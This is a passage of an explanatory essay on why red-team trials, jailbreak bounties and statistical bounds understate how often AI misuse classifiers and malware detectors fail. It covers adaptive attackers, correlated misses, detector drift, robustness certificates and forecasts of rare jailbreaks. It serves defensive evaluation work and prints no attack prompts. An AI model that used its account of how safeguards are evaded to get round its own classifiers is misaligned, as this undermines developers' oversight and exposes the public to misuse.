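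Developers can run a misuse classifier on 2,995 prompts quickly, so the number of trials is much less of an obstacle for AI. It is harder to find 2,995 prompts that are independent and resemble what attackers will send. For example, 3,000 variations on 30 jailbreaks are not 3,000 independent tests.

### Testing for very low failure rates

Engineers met the same problem in aircraft and other systems where a software failure can kill people. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that failure rate, one copy would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. By the rule of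 three, showing with 95% confidence that the system met the requirement would take about three times as much testing, with no failures.

Butler and Finelli's result depends on how quickly a tester can run through the inputs. If a system receives one input a month in normal use and a tester can check each one in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from more than a million years to 16 days. They did not think this would help with aircraft controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. They also noted that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

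Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They calculated that someone with no prior opinion about a program, after watching it run for a certain time without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justifies an even bet on the next thousand, but gives very little information about the next million. The corresponding calculation for MIT, again starting with every miss rate equally likely, gives a 51% chance of getting through another 41 similar apps without a miss.

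Someone who starts with stronger beliefs can reach stronger conclusions. But in Littlewood and Strigini's example, a person who wants to conclude from a thousand hours of testing that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without failure has to believe something close to that beforehand. The test then adds little, and the case for the system depends on whatever justified the earlier belief.

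A developer might do better by using the history of repairs. Software engineers have models that predict reliability from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix the faults. Littlewood and Strigini applied one to a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, the testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, this ratio had risen to 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so each further improvement takes longer as the remaining faults cause failures less often. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

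Butler and Finelli extended the trend for six experimental programs until each would meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. Finding the last bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. APAC's research teams and AI developers also repair what their red teams find, and there is little reason to expect the remaining weaknesses to be as easy to find as the first ones. An attacker who looks for rare faults may find them much sooner, because these calculations assume that inputs arrive as they do in ordinary use.

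Another possible shortcut is to combine several detectors. If three detectors each miss 1% of harmful items and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same item only once in a million, and each 1% rate would be fairly easy to test. Engineers tried the same idea with programs written separately to do the same job. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

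One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. This can happen even when the programmers had no contact with one another.

For example, all seven APAC teams got the app Entomologist wrong in 3A. If each team's errors had fallen on the ten apps at random, the chance that all seven would get the same app wrong would have been at most 0.4%. It is much more likely that Entomologist was hard for every team. An input classifier and an output classifier may likewise miss the same attacks, so an AI developer can't multiply their miss rates to get the miss rate of the two together. The developer has to test the combination, which again requires a very large number of trials.

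### What the bound applies to

If the assumptions about independence and the tool hold, 7.0% is an upper bound on MIT's miss rate for further apps produced and analysed in the same way as the 41. Those were readable Java apps with their source code, examined by MIT's own analysts, who knew that every app was malicious and had the Oracle to correct them. Changing any of these conditions might change the miss rate, and the formula can't be used to estimate by how much.

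More trials of the same kind would not solve this. If MIT had caught 2,995 such apps in a row, the bound would be 0.1%, but it would still apply only to such apps. Littlewood and Strigini write that, for software in general, test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in real use, and that a program's reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in a different one.

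## Why trial attackers are not a random sample of real ones

Suppose a malware author writes 20 versions of an app, and a store's detector would miss one of them. If the author can try all 20 on a copy of the detector, only the version it misses will reach the store. The detector's miss rate is then 5% for the versions the author wrote, but 100% for the versions the store receives.

A statistical bound requires random draws from a fixed population of harmful items. Real attackers do not produce a fixed population, because they choose items partly for their ability to evade the detector. If the developer fixes a weakness, attackers stop submitting the items that exploited it and look for others. The population therefore depends on the detector, and nobody can sample it before the detector is in use.

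A malware author who can't test against a store's own detector can still test against other products. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder malware is to detect after this sort of selection. They collected over 3.2 million files from VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products. These included 6,315 malicious files that no product flagged at first but that at least five flagged a month or more later. The researchers set these evasive files aside and trained a detector on other files.

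If we pick one malicious and one harmless file at random from Joyce and colleagues' ordinary test set, the detector rates the harmless one as more suspicious about 0.3% of the time. With a malicious file from the evasive set, this happens 4.6% of the time, or 15 times as often. For a detector trained only on Android apps, the figure rises from 1.3% to 9.0%. Joyce and colleagues prefer another measure, which falls much more steeply, but it also depends on the share of malware in the test. Half of the Android apps in the ordinary test were malicious, and about 1% in the evasive one.

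The people who wrote the evasive files could not have tested them on this detector, which did not exist yet. The files had got past other products, and that was enough to make them harder to catch.

The same problem affects statistical guarantees for AI safeguards. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to certify that an AI model screening for attacks misses no more than a chosen share of them, partly by using the Clopper-Pearson bound. The certificate holds only if future attacks come from the same distribution as the test items. According to the paper, a change in the mix of attacks or users can invalidate the certificate, which also does not cover adaptive attackers.

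### The case for a stronger red team

The best argument for treating a red team's results as an upper bound doesn't require a random sample of real attackers. If the red team is better at evading the detector than real attackers are, its success rate will be higher than theirs, so any upper bound on its rate will also be an upper bound on theirs.

The count of misses gives an upper bound on the chance that an item from the red team gets through. The same bound holds for items from real attackers if they are no more likely to get through than the red team's. By this reasoning, a store that expected only attackers weaker than APAC's red teams could use MIT's 7.0% as a cautious bound.

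The count of misses can't show that *R* ≤ *T*. We can be confident of that only if the red team is at least as capable as real attackers in every respect that matters and uses all of that capability to get items through. Extra strength in one respect does not make up for a gap in another. Suppose a detector has two weaknesses. Using the first, professionals get through 10% of the time and amateurs 2%. Using the second, anyone gets through 60% of the time, but the trial's rules exclude it. Professionals in the trial will then succeed 10% of the time, while amateurs outside it will succeed 60% of the time.

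The 2025 Robust Android Malware Detection Competition gives some idea of how much an attacker's knowledge can matter. In one track, the simulated attacker knew which features of an app the detectors examined and could query them without limit, seeing a confidence score each time. In another, the attacker knew neither the detector nor its features. According to *DeepTrust*, a paper by the winners of the first track, their detector missed 22% of 1,250 malicious apps, both when the apps were unaltered and after the uninformed attacker had changed up to 100 features in each. It missed 80% after the informed attacker had altered the apps under the same limit.

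An upper bound calculated from the unaltered apps would have been about 24%. But the attackers' knowledge may not explain the whole difference. The informed attacker edited a list of features instead of the app itself, and some edited lists may not correspond to any working app. The 80% could therefore be too high for attackers who must produce working malware.

*The Attacker Moves Second* argues that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to the defence and has ample computing power. Its adaptive attackers defeated 12 defences whose original testers had used collections of known jailbreaks. Those collections may have been more dangerous than anything an ordinary user would try, but they were less dangerous than an attacker who studied the defence.

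### How APAC's red teams measure up

The companies that attacked Washington's tool had advantages that a real malware author would lack, such as its source code and the results of earlier batches, and they used what they learned. According to Ernst and colleagues, the red teams at first made some malicious behaviour run only under particular conditions, such as at a certain time of day, but stopped when the tool's warnings made these conditions easy to spot. Their apps came with only a few sentences of documentation, so the analysts had considerably less documentation to work with than a typical app store provides.

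In other respects, the red teams had fewer options than a real attacker might. The rules banned obfuscation and native code. Washington's tool can't analyse native code without help. Ernst and colleagues had in mind a high-security store that would require source code from every developer. If such a store also banned both techniques, real attackers would face the same restrictions as the red teams. But for a store that accepts ordinary compiled apps, the trial provides no evidence about malware that uses obfuscation or native code.

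The trial also left out one form of deception. Ernst and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could write a misleading justification for a declared flow or an overridden warning. The red teams' apps came without declarations, so the teams could not mislead a reviewer in this way.

The red teams did not design every app to be especially hard to catch. After surveying real mobile malware, they wrote some apps that resembled it, some that used new ideas and some that targeted the tool's limitations. They wanted to find out how well the tool might work in practice and how someone could defeat it.

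Estimating the average miss rate in practice requires apps typical of real malware, while an upper bound based on a stronger red team requires apps that are all as evasive as the red team can make them. A mixture is not ideal for either purpose. If, for example, 19 of the 57 malicious apps were typical malware and Washington's tool caught all of those, its 12 misses were all among the other 38, and its miss rate on those 38 was 32%, compared with 21% overall. Ernst and colleagues write that they have "no assurance" that the malware was representative in its types or its quality.

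The stronger-attacker argument seems fairly persuasive for a store that enforces APAC's rules and keeps its tools secret, since attackers there would have much less information than the red teams did. But the store would still rely on 20 people having thought of everything an outsider might try.

### Who takes part in a bounty

Bounty participants also have advantages over many of the people AI developers worry about. Anthropic's classifiers are partly meant to stop someone without scientific training from getting help with a weapon. Such a person probably has less practice at jailbreaking than an invited red teamer, and nobody grades their answers. If they had to find a jailbreak alone, bounty results might well overstate their chances of success.

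Real attackers may not have to find a jailbreak themselves, because they can copy a published one. The relevant comparison is then between the best participant in the bounty and the best person outside it who shares methods with others. *The Attacker Moves Second* points out that human red teamers vary in skill, so a large number of participants does not guarantee that any of them is among the best.

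Participants and real attackers can also differ in their time, tools and access. Gray Swan's participants could not use highly automated attacks, and those in Anthropic's public challenge had a week. A real attacker may have months and a program that sends requests automatically. But the developer can ban real attackers, while it has little reason to ban participants in a bounty.

Money affects how long people keep trying. Suppose a security researcher thinks that 100 hours of work would give a 5% chance of winning $35,000, the top reward in Anthropic's later bounties. The expected pay is $17.50 an hour, and a skilled researcher can probably earn more elsewhere. Someone who badly wants the harmful answers doesn't have that reason to stop. A bounty that pays mainly for universal jailbreaks also gives participants little reason to look for one that answers a single question, even if that is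 the only answer a particular attacker needs.

Finally, a participant who finds a jailbreak might not report it, especially if they want to misuse it. They might also want to sell it or save it for a bounty that pays more. Anthropic's top reward more than doubled after the first bounty, so waiting could have paid off if the jailbreak still worked.

If each participant finds a universal jailbreak with probability *q* and reports it with probability *r*, the chance of a report from each participant is *qr*. None of the 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty submitted a valid report, so the upper bound on *qr* is 1.6%. The bound on *q* is also 1.6% if everyone reports what they find, but it rises to 3.2% if only half do and 16% if one in ten does. The developer might find unreported jailbreaks in its logs, but only if it can recognise answers that its classifiers missed.

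### How detectors decline

Even if a trial's attackers matched the real ones, the match would not last. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, who organised the Android competition, note that machine-learning malware detectors tend to get worse quickly as apps change, so developers have to keep retraining them on newly labelled data.

Researchers measure this by training a detector on older items and testing it on newer ones. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) used 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. *Moirae* (2026) compares a new Android detector with older ones on apps from 2017 to 2021. The table gives some results as F1 scores, which combine the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector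 scores 100.

| Source | Detector | Training data | Early result | Late result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piet and colleagues | Jailbreak detector, never updated | First month of data | 0.2% of jailbreaks missed | 5.5% missed, nine months later |
| *Moirae* | CL-Malware, an older detector | 2011–2016 | 92% accuracy in 2017 | 62% accuracy in 2021 |
| Kamol and colleagues | Standard classifier (LightGBM) reading app files | 2013 | F1 of 92 in 2014 | F1 of 36 on average, 2018–2025 |
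| Kamol and colleagues | Best of two methods that update the detector | Up to 400 newly labelled apps a month | F1 of 96 in 2014 | F1 of 71, 2018–2025 |

The first row is the most relevant to misuse classifiers. The miss rate rose to more than 27 times its original value, even though Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked, and Piet and colleagues sampled these in proportion to their votes. The mix therefore changed as people found new jailbreaks and recommended them to one another. However precisely a tester had estimated the 0.2% at the start, the upper bound would have been far too low nine months later.

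Retraining the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut its miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Piet and colleagues explain that this works because most universal jailbreaks evolve slowly. It fails on completely new kinds, because a detector that labels a new jailbreak as harmless is then retrained on that wrong label.

The fall in F1 from 92 to 36 probably makes the standard malware classifier look worse than it was. Kamol and colleagues also report that its chance of rating a random malicious app above a random harmless one fell only from 98% to 84%, so resetting the alarm threshold might have recovered some of the loss. F1 also depends on how much of each year's sample is malware. On the other hand, Kamol and colleagues counted an app as malware only if at least four antivirus products had flagged it, and as harmless if none had, so malware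 that fooled every product could not count as a miss.

Newer methods may decline more slowly. *Moirae* uses AI agents that run an app and watch what it does, with no training on older malware, and its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% in all five years. But in 2021 it missed around 23% of the malware, because some malicious behaviour did not start during the test run. Its overall accuracy that year was still about 91% because it classified most harmless apps correctly.

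A detector that copes with gradual change can still fail against a deliberate attack. In one track of the Android competition, detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 were tested on four sets of apps from 2020 to 2022. The older detector DREBIN came first, with an average F1 of about 79, according to *DeepTrust*. In the track with an informed attacker, DREBIN caught 77% of the unaltered malware but none of the malware in which the attacker had altered up to 100 features.

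### Guarantees for every change in a defined set

To bound the worst case, a developer can define a set of changes that an attacker might make and prove that none of them alters the detector's verdict. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, define a robustness certificate for an item *x* as a guarantee that

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*′) for every *x*′ in *N*(*x*),

where *f* is the detector's verdict and *N*(*x*) is a set of items close to *x*. They produced certificates for a malware detector that reads a program as a sequence of bytes. Their set contains every file that someone could make from the original by inserting, deleting or replacing up to a certain number of bytes. The attacker can know everything about the detector and have unlimited computing power.

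The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the file, deleting each byte at random with probability *p*.
2. Run the detector on every copy. The final verdict is "malicious" if it labels more than half of them malicious.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound, *μ*, on the share of all such copies that the detector would label malicious.
4. Work out how many bytes an attacker would have to change to bring that share down to one half.

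The last step works because random deletion often removes the attacker's changes. If an attacker replaces *r* bytes, the chance that all *r* disappear is *pʳ*, and what remains is then just what would have remained of the original. The attack can therefore lower the share by at most 1 − *pʳ*, and the verdict can't change as long as

*μ* − (1 − *pʳ*) > 1/2.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements.

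For example, suppose *p* is 99.5% and the attacker can change 128 bytes. Then *pʳ* is about 0.526, so the attack can lower the share by at most 47.4 percentage points. If *μ* is at least 97.5%, no change of up to 128 bytes can get the file past the detector. Checking every possible change individually would take more than 10³⁰⁸ runs of the detector, while this method takes roughly a thousand.

The lower bound *μ* is calculated with the same kind of statistics as the bounds on a red team's success, but here the assumptions hold by design because the tester makes the deletions independently and at random. The certificate holds with high probability, and the method gives no certificate when the result is too close.

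Huang and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91% for changes of up to 128 bytes, meaning that the detector classified 91% of the test files correctly and no change within that limit could alter those verdicts. The guarantee holds for every such change, but the 91% is an average over the test files, so it applies to other files only if the test files are representative of them.

The certificate also covers only a small set of changes. With *p* at 99.5%, it can cover at most 138 bytes of changes, even if the detector labels every copy malicious. Raising *p* to 99.9% extends the limit to 692 bytes but leaves the detector only one byte in a thousand to read. A malware author can change far more than that or write a new program. No certificate could cover unlimited changes, because enough edits will turn any malicious file into a harmless one, and a useful detector must give the two files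 different verdicts.

A guarantee about a particular property can cover more programs than one about a number of changes. Washington's guarantee about undeclared information flows, for example, covers any Java program that the tool can fully analyse, even a new one. The red teams got 12 malicious apps past the tool without finding an error in this guarantee, because all 12 fell outside it. Ten involved no improper flow. The other two sent unencrypted information to a permitted destination, and the tool's rules could not require encryption.

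Researchers have mostly certified language models against small changes in wording. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, such as swapping a word for a synonym. It gives tighter bounds than earlier methods and needs less computation. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that process images as well as text, concludes that certification works best for the components that interpret the input. Certifying how a complete model writes text and follows instructions remains difficult, so current guarantees largely don't cover attacks on its safety rules.

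Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can rewrite the whole request or spread it over a long conversation. To certify a misuse classifier against such attacks, a developer would need a precise definition of which texts ask for the same harmful information. Counting changed words can't define this set, because two requests can have the same purpose with no words in common, and changing one word can make a harmful request harmless.

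## How failure grows with effort and the number of attackers

A developer who can't predict what share of attacks will get past a detector may still be able to measure how much work a first success takes. If a red team works for 3,000 hours and finds nothing, attackers like them will probably need a lot of time. To estimate the chance that someone who works longer will succeed, or that at least one of a thousand people working separately will, the developer also needs a model of how success depends on effort.

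### Effort in place of time

Reliability engineers describe a machine by how long it is likely to run before it next fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues tried to do the same for deliberate attacks. They replaced time with the attacker's effort, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Effort combines money, hours, experience and ability, and includes work that the system's owner never sees, such as practising on a different system.

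Let *E* be the effort an attacker has spent when the first breach occurs. The chance that the system withstands an attack of effort *e* is then

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*).

Littlewood and colleagues call the probability that an attacker spends effort *e* without a breach the security function, *R*(*e*). The hazard rate is the chance of a breach per extra unit of effort, given that there has been none so far. If the hazard rate is a constant *λ*, then *R*(*e*) = exp(−*λe*), and the average effort to the first breach is 1/*λ*.

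Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants in Anthropic's first bounty spent at least 3,242 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the hazard rate is constant, the 95% lower bound on the average effort needed to find one is 3,242/3.0, or about 1,080 hours. An attacker with 100 hours would then have at most a 9% chance of success.

Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that the hazard rate is constant. Attackers are likely to start with the ideas they think most promising, so the rate should fall as they use these up. But attackers also learn from their failures, which should raise it. The two effects might roughly cancel out, and Littlewood and colleagues left the question to experiments. They also allowed that some systems might never be breached, however much effort an attacker spent.

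A constant hazard rate also implies that many small attacks are equivalent to a few large ones, and Littlewood and colleagues doubted that they are. The bounty's 3,242 hours average about 18 hours for each of the 183 active participants. If the hazard rate rises with experience, the bounty is poor evidence about someone who works on the problem for 500 hours.

The public challenge of February 2025 provides slight evidence that the rate can rise. All four successes came in the last two of its seven days. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. However, Anthropic announced the prizes only on the third day, and participants needed time to get through eight levels, so the pattern may reflect the challenge's design as much as what participants learned.

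### Experiments with student attackers

Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, described a pilot experiment to test whether effort could be measured in practice. As far as they knew, it was the first attempt. Final-year computer engineering students with a strong interest in computers attacked a network of 22 workstations at a Swedish university while other people used it as normal. Each student had an ordinary user account. The organisers planted no weaknesses, and the usual system administrator stayed in charge. An experimenter monitored both sides, and the students reported what they did.

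Olovsson and colleagues thought effort should reflect an attacker's education, skill and experience as well as time and money. They had no obvious way to combine these into one number, so they tried to pick students with similar expertise. From the pilot, they mainly learned how to run a larger experiment.

In a later experiment, undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded data on their attempts. Jonsson and Olovsson (1996), in *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process*, used this and similar experiments to propose that an attack has three phases:

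- **Learning:** Attackers rarely succeed, and any breach is mostly luck.
- **Standard attack:** The chance of success is considerably higher.
- **Innovative attack:** The chance falls again, presumably because the attackers have run out of familiar methods and must invent new ones.

During the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, as they would with a constant hazard rate. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) concluded that traditional reliability methods might therefore apply.

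This supports the constant-rate model only for the standard phase. The students were breaking into an ordinary network with enough weaknesses for repeated breaches. AI developers train their classifiers on known jailbreaks, so a bounty participant may have little success with familiar methods and soon have to invent new ones. The experiments don't establish a constant rate for that kind of search, but they suggest that a detector will look stronger than it is if the trial ends while participants are still learning.

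The exponential model might not be the best choice. *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014), a larger study of recorded intrusions, found that a Pareto distribution fits the time to the first intrusion better. A Pareto distribution has a falling hazard rate, so the longer a system has lasted, the less likely it is to be compromised in the next hour. The rate can fall without attackers getting worse if some systems are easier to break into than others, because the easy ones are compromised first and the survivors are mostly hard ones. The study also found that later intrusions into the same system tended to take less time.

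### From one attacker to many

Suppose that each attacker has a chance *p* of finding a way past a detector, and that *n* attackers work independently. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

None of the 183 participants in Anthropic's first bounty found a universal jailbreak, which puts an upper bound of 1.6% on *p*. The table shows what this value and two lower ones would mean for different numbers of attackers.

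| Number of attackers | *p* = 1.6% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 80% | 9.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A 1.6% upper bound on an attacker's chance of finding a universal jailbreak is reassuring if there is only one attacker, but not if there are a thousand. Even if the true chance were 0.1% per attacker, at least one of the thousand would more likely than not succeed.

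By the same formula, a developer needs a trial with about 58*N* participants and no successes to conclude with 95% confidence that *N* real attackers have at most a 5% chance of even one success among them. The multiplier is ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58, so 1,000 attackers would require about 58,000 participants. If the developer will accept a 50% chance of a success, the multiplier falls to 4.3, and the 183 participants in the bounty are enough for 42 attackers.

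These calculations depend heavily on whether the attackers' attempts are independent. Suppose there are 1,000 possible ideas, only one works, and each of 1,000 attackers has time to try one. If nobody knows which idea works, each attacker has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% if they choose independently at random, but only 0.1% if they all read the same article and try the same idea. If they coordinate so that each tries a different idea, one of them is certain to succeed.

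Littlewood and colleagues suggested that attackers might all draw on the same fairly small set of ideas, or might cooperate and deliberately try different ones. They also noted that failed attempts can be valuable, since someone who has ruled out most of the possible passwords to a system could sell that list to another attacker, who would then need less effort to get in.

Attackers also share the same target. Suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of having no weakness that anyone could find, and a 10% chance of having one that each attacker would find with probability 1%. The average value of *p* is again 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attackers succeeds is about 10% instead of 63%. To rely on this lower figure, a developer would need good evidence that the classifier probably has no such weakness. The record of earlier systems is evidence against this, since the UK AI Security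 Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that its testers have found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

The first success matters so much because others can copy a universal jailbreak. The developer's safety then depends on the best or luckiest attacker.

Anthropic's public challenge is consistent with this reasoning. It had 339 participants, nearly twice as many as the first bounty, and one of the successful entries used a clear universal jailbreak. If every participant in both trials had a 0.3% chance of finding one, the bounty would have had a 58% chance of producing none, and the challenge a 64% chance of producing at least one. But the two results don't test the formula, because Anthropic changed the system and the rules between the trials, which could easily have changed *p*.

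### Forecasting the most successful prompt

A trial with no successes may still contain information about how close the attackers came. A chatbot that answers a question once in 1,000 tries is more vulnerable than one that always refuses, but a single try would probably get a refusal from both. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used information about how close prompts came to succeeding to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts than they had tested.

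Their method looks at the chance *p* that a prompt produces the harmful behaviour, which varies from prompt to prompt. Larger sets of prompts tend to include more successful ones, and the method estimates how quickly the best prompt improves:

1. Measure *p* for each prompt in a small test set.
2. Convert each value to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the number of prompts.
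4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in 10,000 tries, and the best of 1,000 works once in 1,000. The tenfold increase in prompts multiplied −log *p* by three-quarters. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the best of 100,000 prompts will work about 2% of the time.

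Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual highest values.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were that close 86% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten best, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

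Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little compute. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated complete answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful content. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the best prompt would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each prompt gets a single try. For prompts with chances *p*₁ to *pₙ*, this is

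1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*),

which is the formula for many attackers with a different chance for each. The total could be high even when no individual prompt worked often.

The forecasts of the best prompt were too low 34% of the time, which is the main difficulty for anyone who wants an upper bound. That is much better than the simpler method's 72%, but a 95% bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. The method also assumes that the test prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who did not adapt, and acknowledged that real attackers may change their prompts in response to the model. A developer can use the method to learn that a small test underestimated failures from the same kind of prompt at a larger scale, but not to predict failures from a new kind.

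It would also need adjustment for a misuse classifier that always gives the same verdict on the same text, because each text's chance of getting past the classifier would be either zero or one, with no small probabilities to extrapolate from. A developer could perhaps use the classifier's internal score instead, which shows how close the text came to the threshold.

### The chance that more testing finds something new

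Software testers have a similar problem when they decide whether to stop testing. Many use fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and runs the software on each one. If no input has revealed a bug, testers want to know the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input will reveal one.

In *STADS* (2018), the computer scientist Marcel Böhme adapts a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. He treats each part of a program that an input can reach as a species. Ecologists infer that many species probably remain unseen if they keep finding new ones, and that their list may be nearly complete once new ones stop turning up.

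The basic calculation is the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of species seen exactly once by the number of samples. If the species are parts of a program, and five of them are each reached by only one of 1,000 inputs, the estimate is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) explains why this is a cautious estimate of the residual risk. An input has to do something new to trigger a new bug, but most inputs that do something new don't trigger one.

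The Good-Turing estimate can be far too high because parts of a program are connected. One unusual input may reach a thousand new parts at once, and this single event raises the estimate sharply. Lee and Böhme therefore count the inputs that reached at least one part no other input reached, instead of counting those parts.

The two estimates were compared with the results of further testing. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new estimate fell to that level after seven minutes and the old one after almost six hours. But on four programs with known bugs, even the new estimate was between about 40 and 350 times the measured chance of finding a new bug. A tester who relied on it would err on the safe side but might test for much longer than necessary.

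All of this assumes that the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But many fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and generate further inputs from it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that the purpose of such a search is to make a discovery more likely over time, and calls the resulting statistical error adaptive bias.

Adaptive bias can make an otherwise cautious estimate of risk dangerously low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates substantially understate the risk when the search adapts. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing while the true risk was still well above the acceptable limit, and reaching it might take orders of magnitude more testing. *STADS* reports that the bias shrinks over a long campaign, as new discoveries become rarer.

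Lee and Böhme tested three estimates designed for adaptive searches. One was too low by a factor of roughly 2,600 on average. The other two were too high, by average factors of about 70 and 33. The last was their own, and it would be the safest choice for a usable bound, though it is imprecise.

An AI developer could try to apply the idea to red-teaming by sorting attempts into kinds and counting how many kinds occurred only once. People would have to decide what counts as a new kind, whereas in fuzzing a computer can record exactly which code an input reached. Human red teamers also build on partial successes, as an adaptive fuzzer does, so a simple estimate would probably be too low. It might still be useful as a warning, because if a red team is finding new kinds of partial success right up to the deadline, the developer has little reason to think that another week would find nothing.

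### How long experts need

The time experts take to find a universal jailbreak is a direct measure of effort. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its experts needed 40 times as long to find biological misuse jailbreaks in one model as in another released six months earlier. Xander Davies of the institute gives the times as 10 minutes for the earlier model and 7 hours for the later one in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025).

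This is a large change, but it rests on only two measured times. Suppose each came from a single search with a constant hazard rate. If the two models were equally hard to jailbreak, the second search would take at least 40 times as long as the first about 2.4% of the time. Without assuming equal difficulty, the 95% lower bound on the true ratio is only about 2. The testers' speed may also have differed for reasons unrelated to how hard the models were to jailbreak, such as what they had learned from the first model.

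The improvement would reduce a single attacker's chance of success more than a group's. Suppose that the average time to succeed rises from 10 minutes to 7 hours, that the hazard rate is constant, and that each attacker is as good as the institute's experts but gives up after an hour. A single attacker's chance falls from over 99% to 13%. With ten independent attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 76%.

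The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the subject. For one model, Davies reported about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Using the 5-hour figure to describe the model's safeguards in general would overstate their strength by a factor of 30. Models with published weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's classifiers, were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

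### Stronger attackers, including AI

Davies found only a weak relationship between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks. Capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies credits improvements in resistance to the effort that developers put into safeguards. A bound from one model therefore can't be applied to its successor just because the successor is more capable.

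Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Fable 5 fit this explanation. The company's automated attacker succeeded far less often against Fable 5 than against two earlier, less capable models. But Fable 5 also had much stricter safeguards, which more likely explain most of the drop.

The attacker's capability matters too, although a weaker attacker can partly compensate with more attempts. Jones and colleagues compared two AI models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, as writers of attack prompts. In one example, Sonnet's best prompt was better than Haiku's when both wrote the same number of prompts, and it improved faster as that number grew. But Haiku could write ten times as many prompts for the same money, so its best prompt within the budget was better.

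Jones and colleagues then used their forecasts to predict which model would do better in 223 combinations of budget, price and sample size. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. When the two models' results differed by a factor of more than 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time. A developer that tests its safeguards with one AI attacker therefore can't assume it has chosen the most dangerous one for a given budget.

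The AI Security Institute's testers found jailbreaks that OpenAI's large automated search of GPT-5.6 had missed, so more computing power doesn't necessarily make up for missing ideas. A thousand copies of one AI attacker are also unlikely to be independent, because they will tend to try similar things. The formula for many attackers would then overstate their combined chance of success, and if all thousand failed, that would be weaker evidence that the detector is hard to evade than if a thousand different people had failed.

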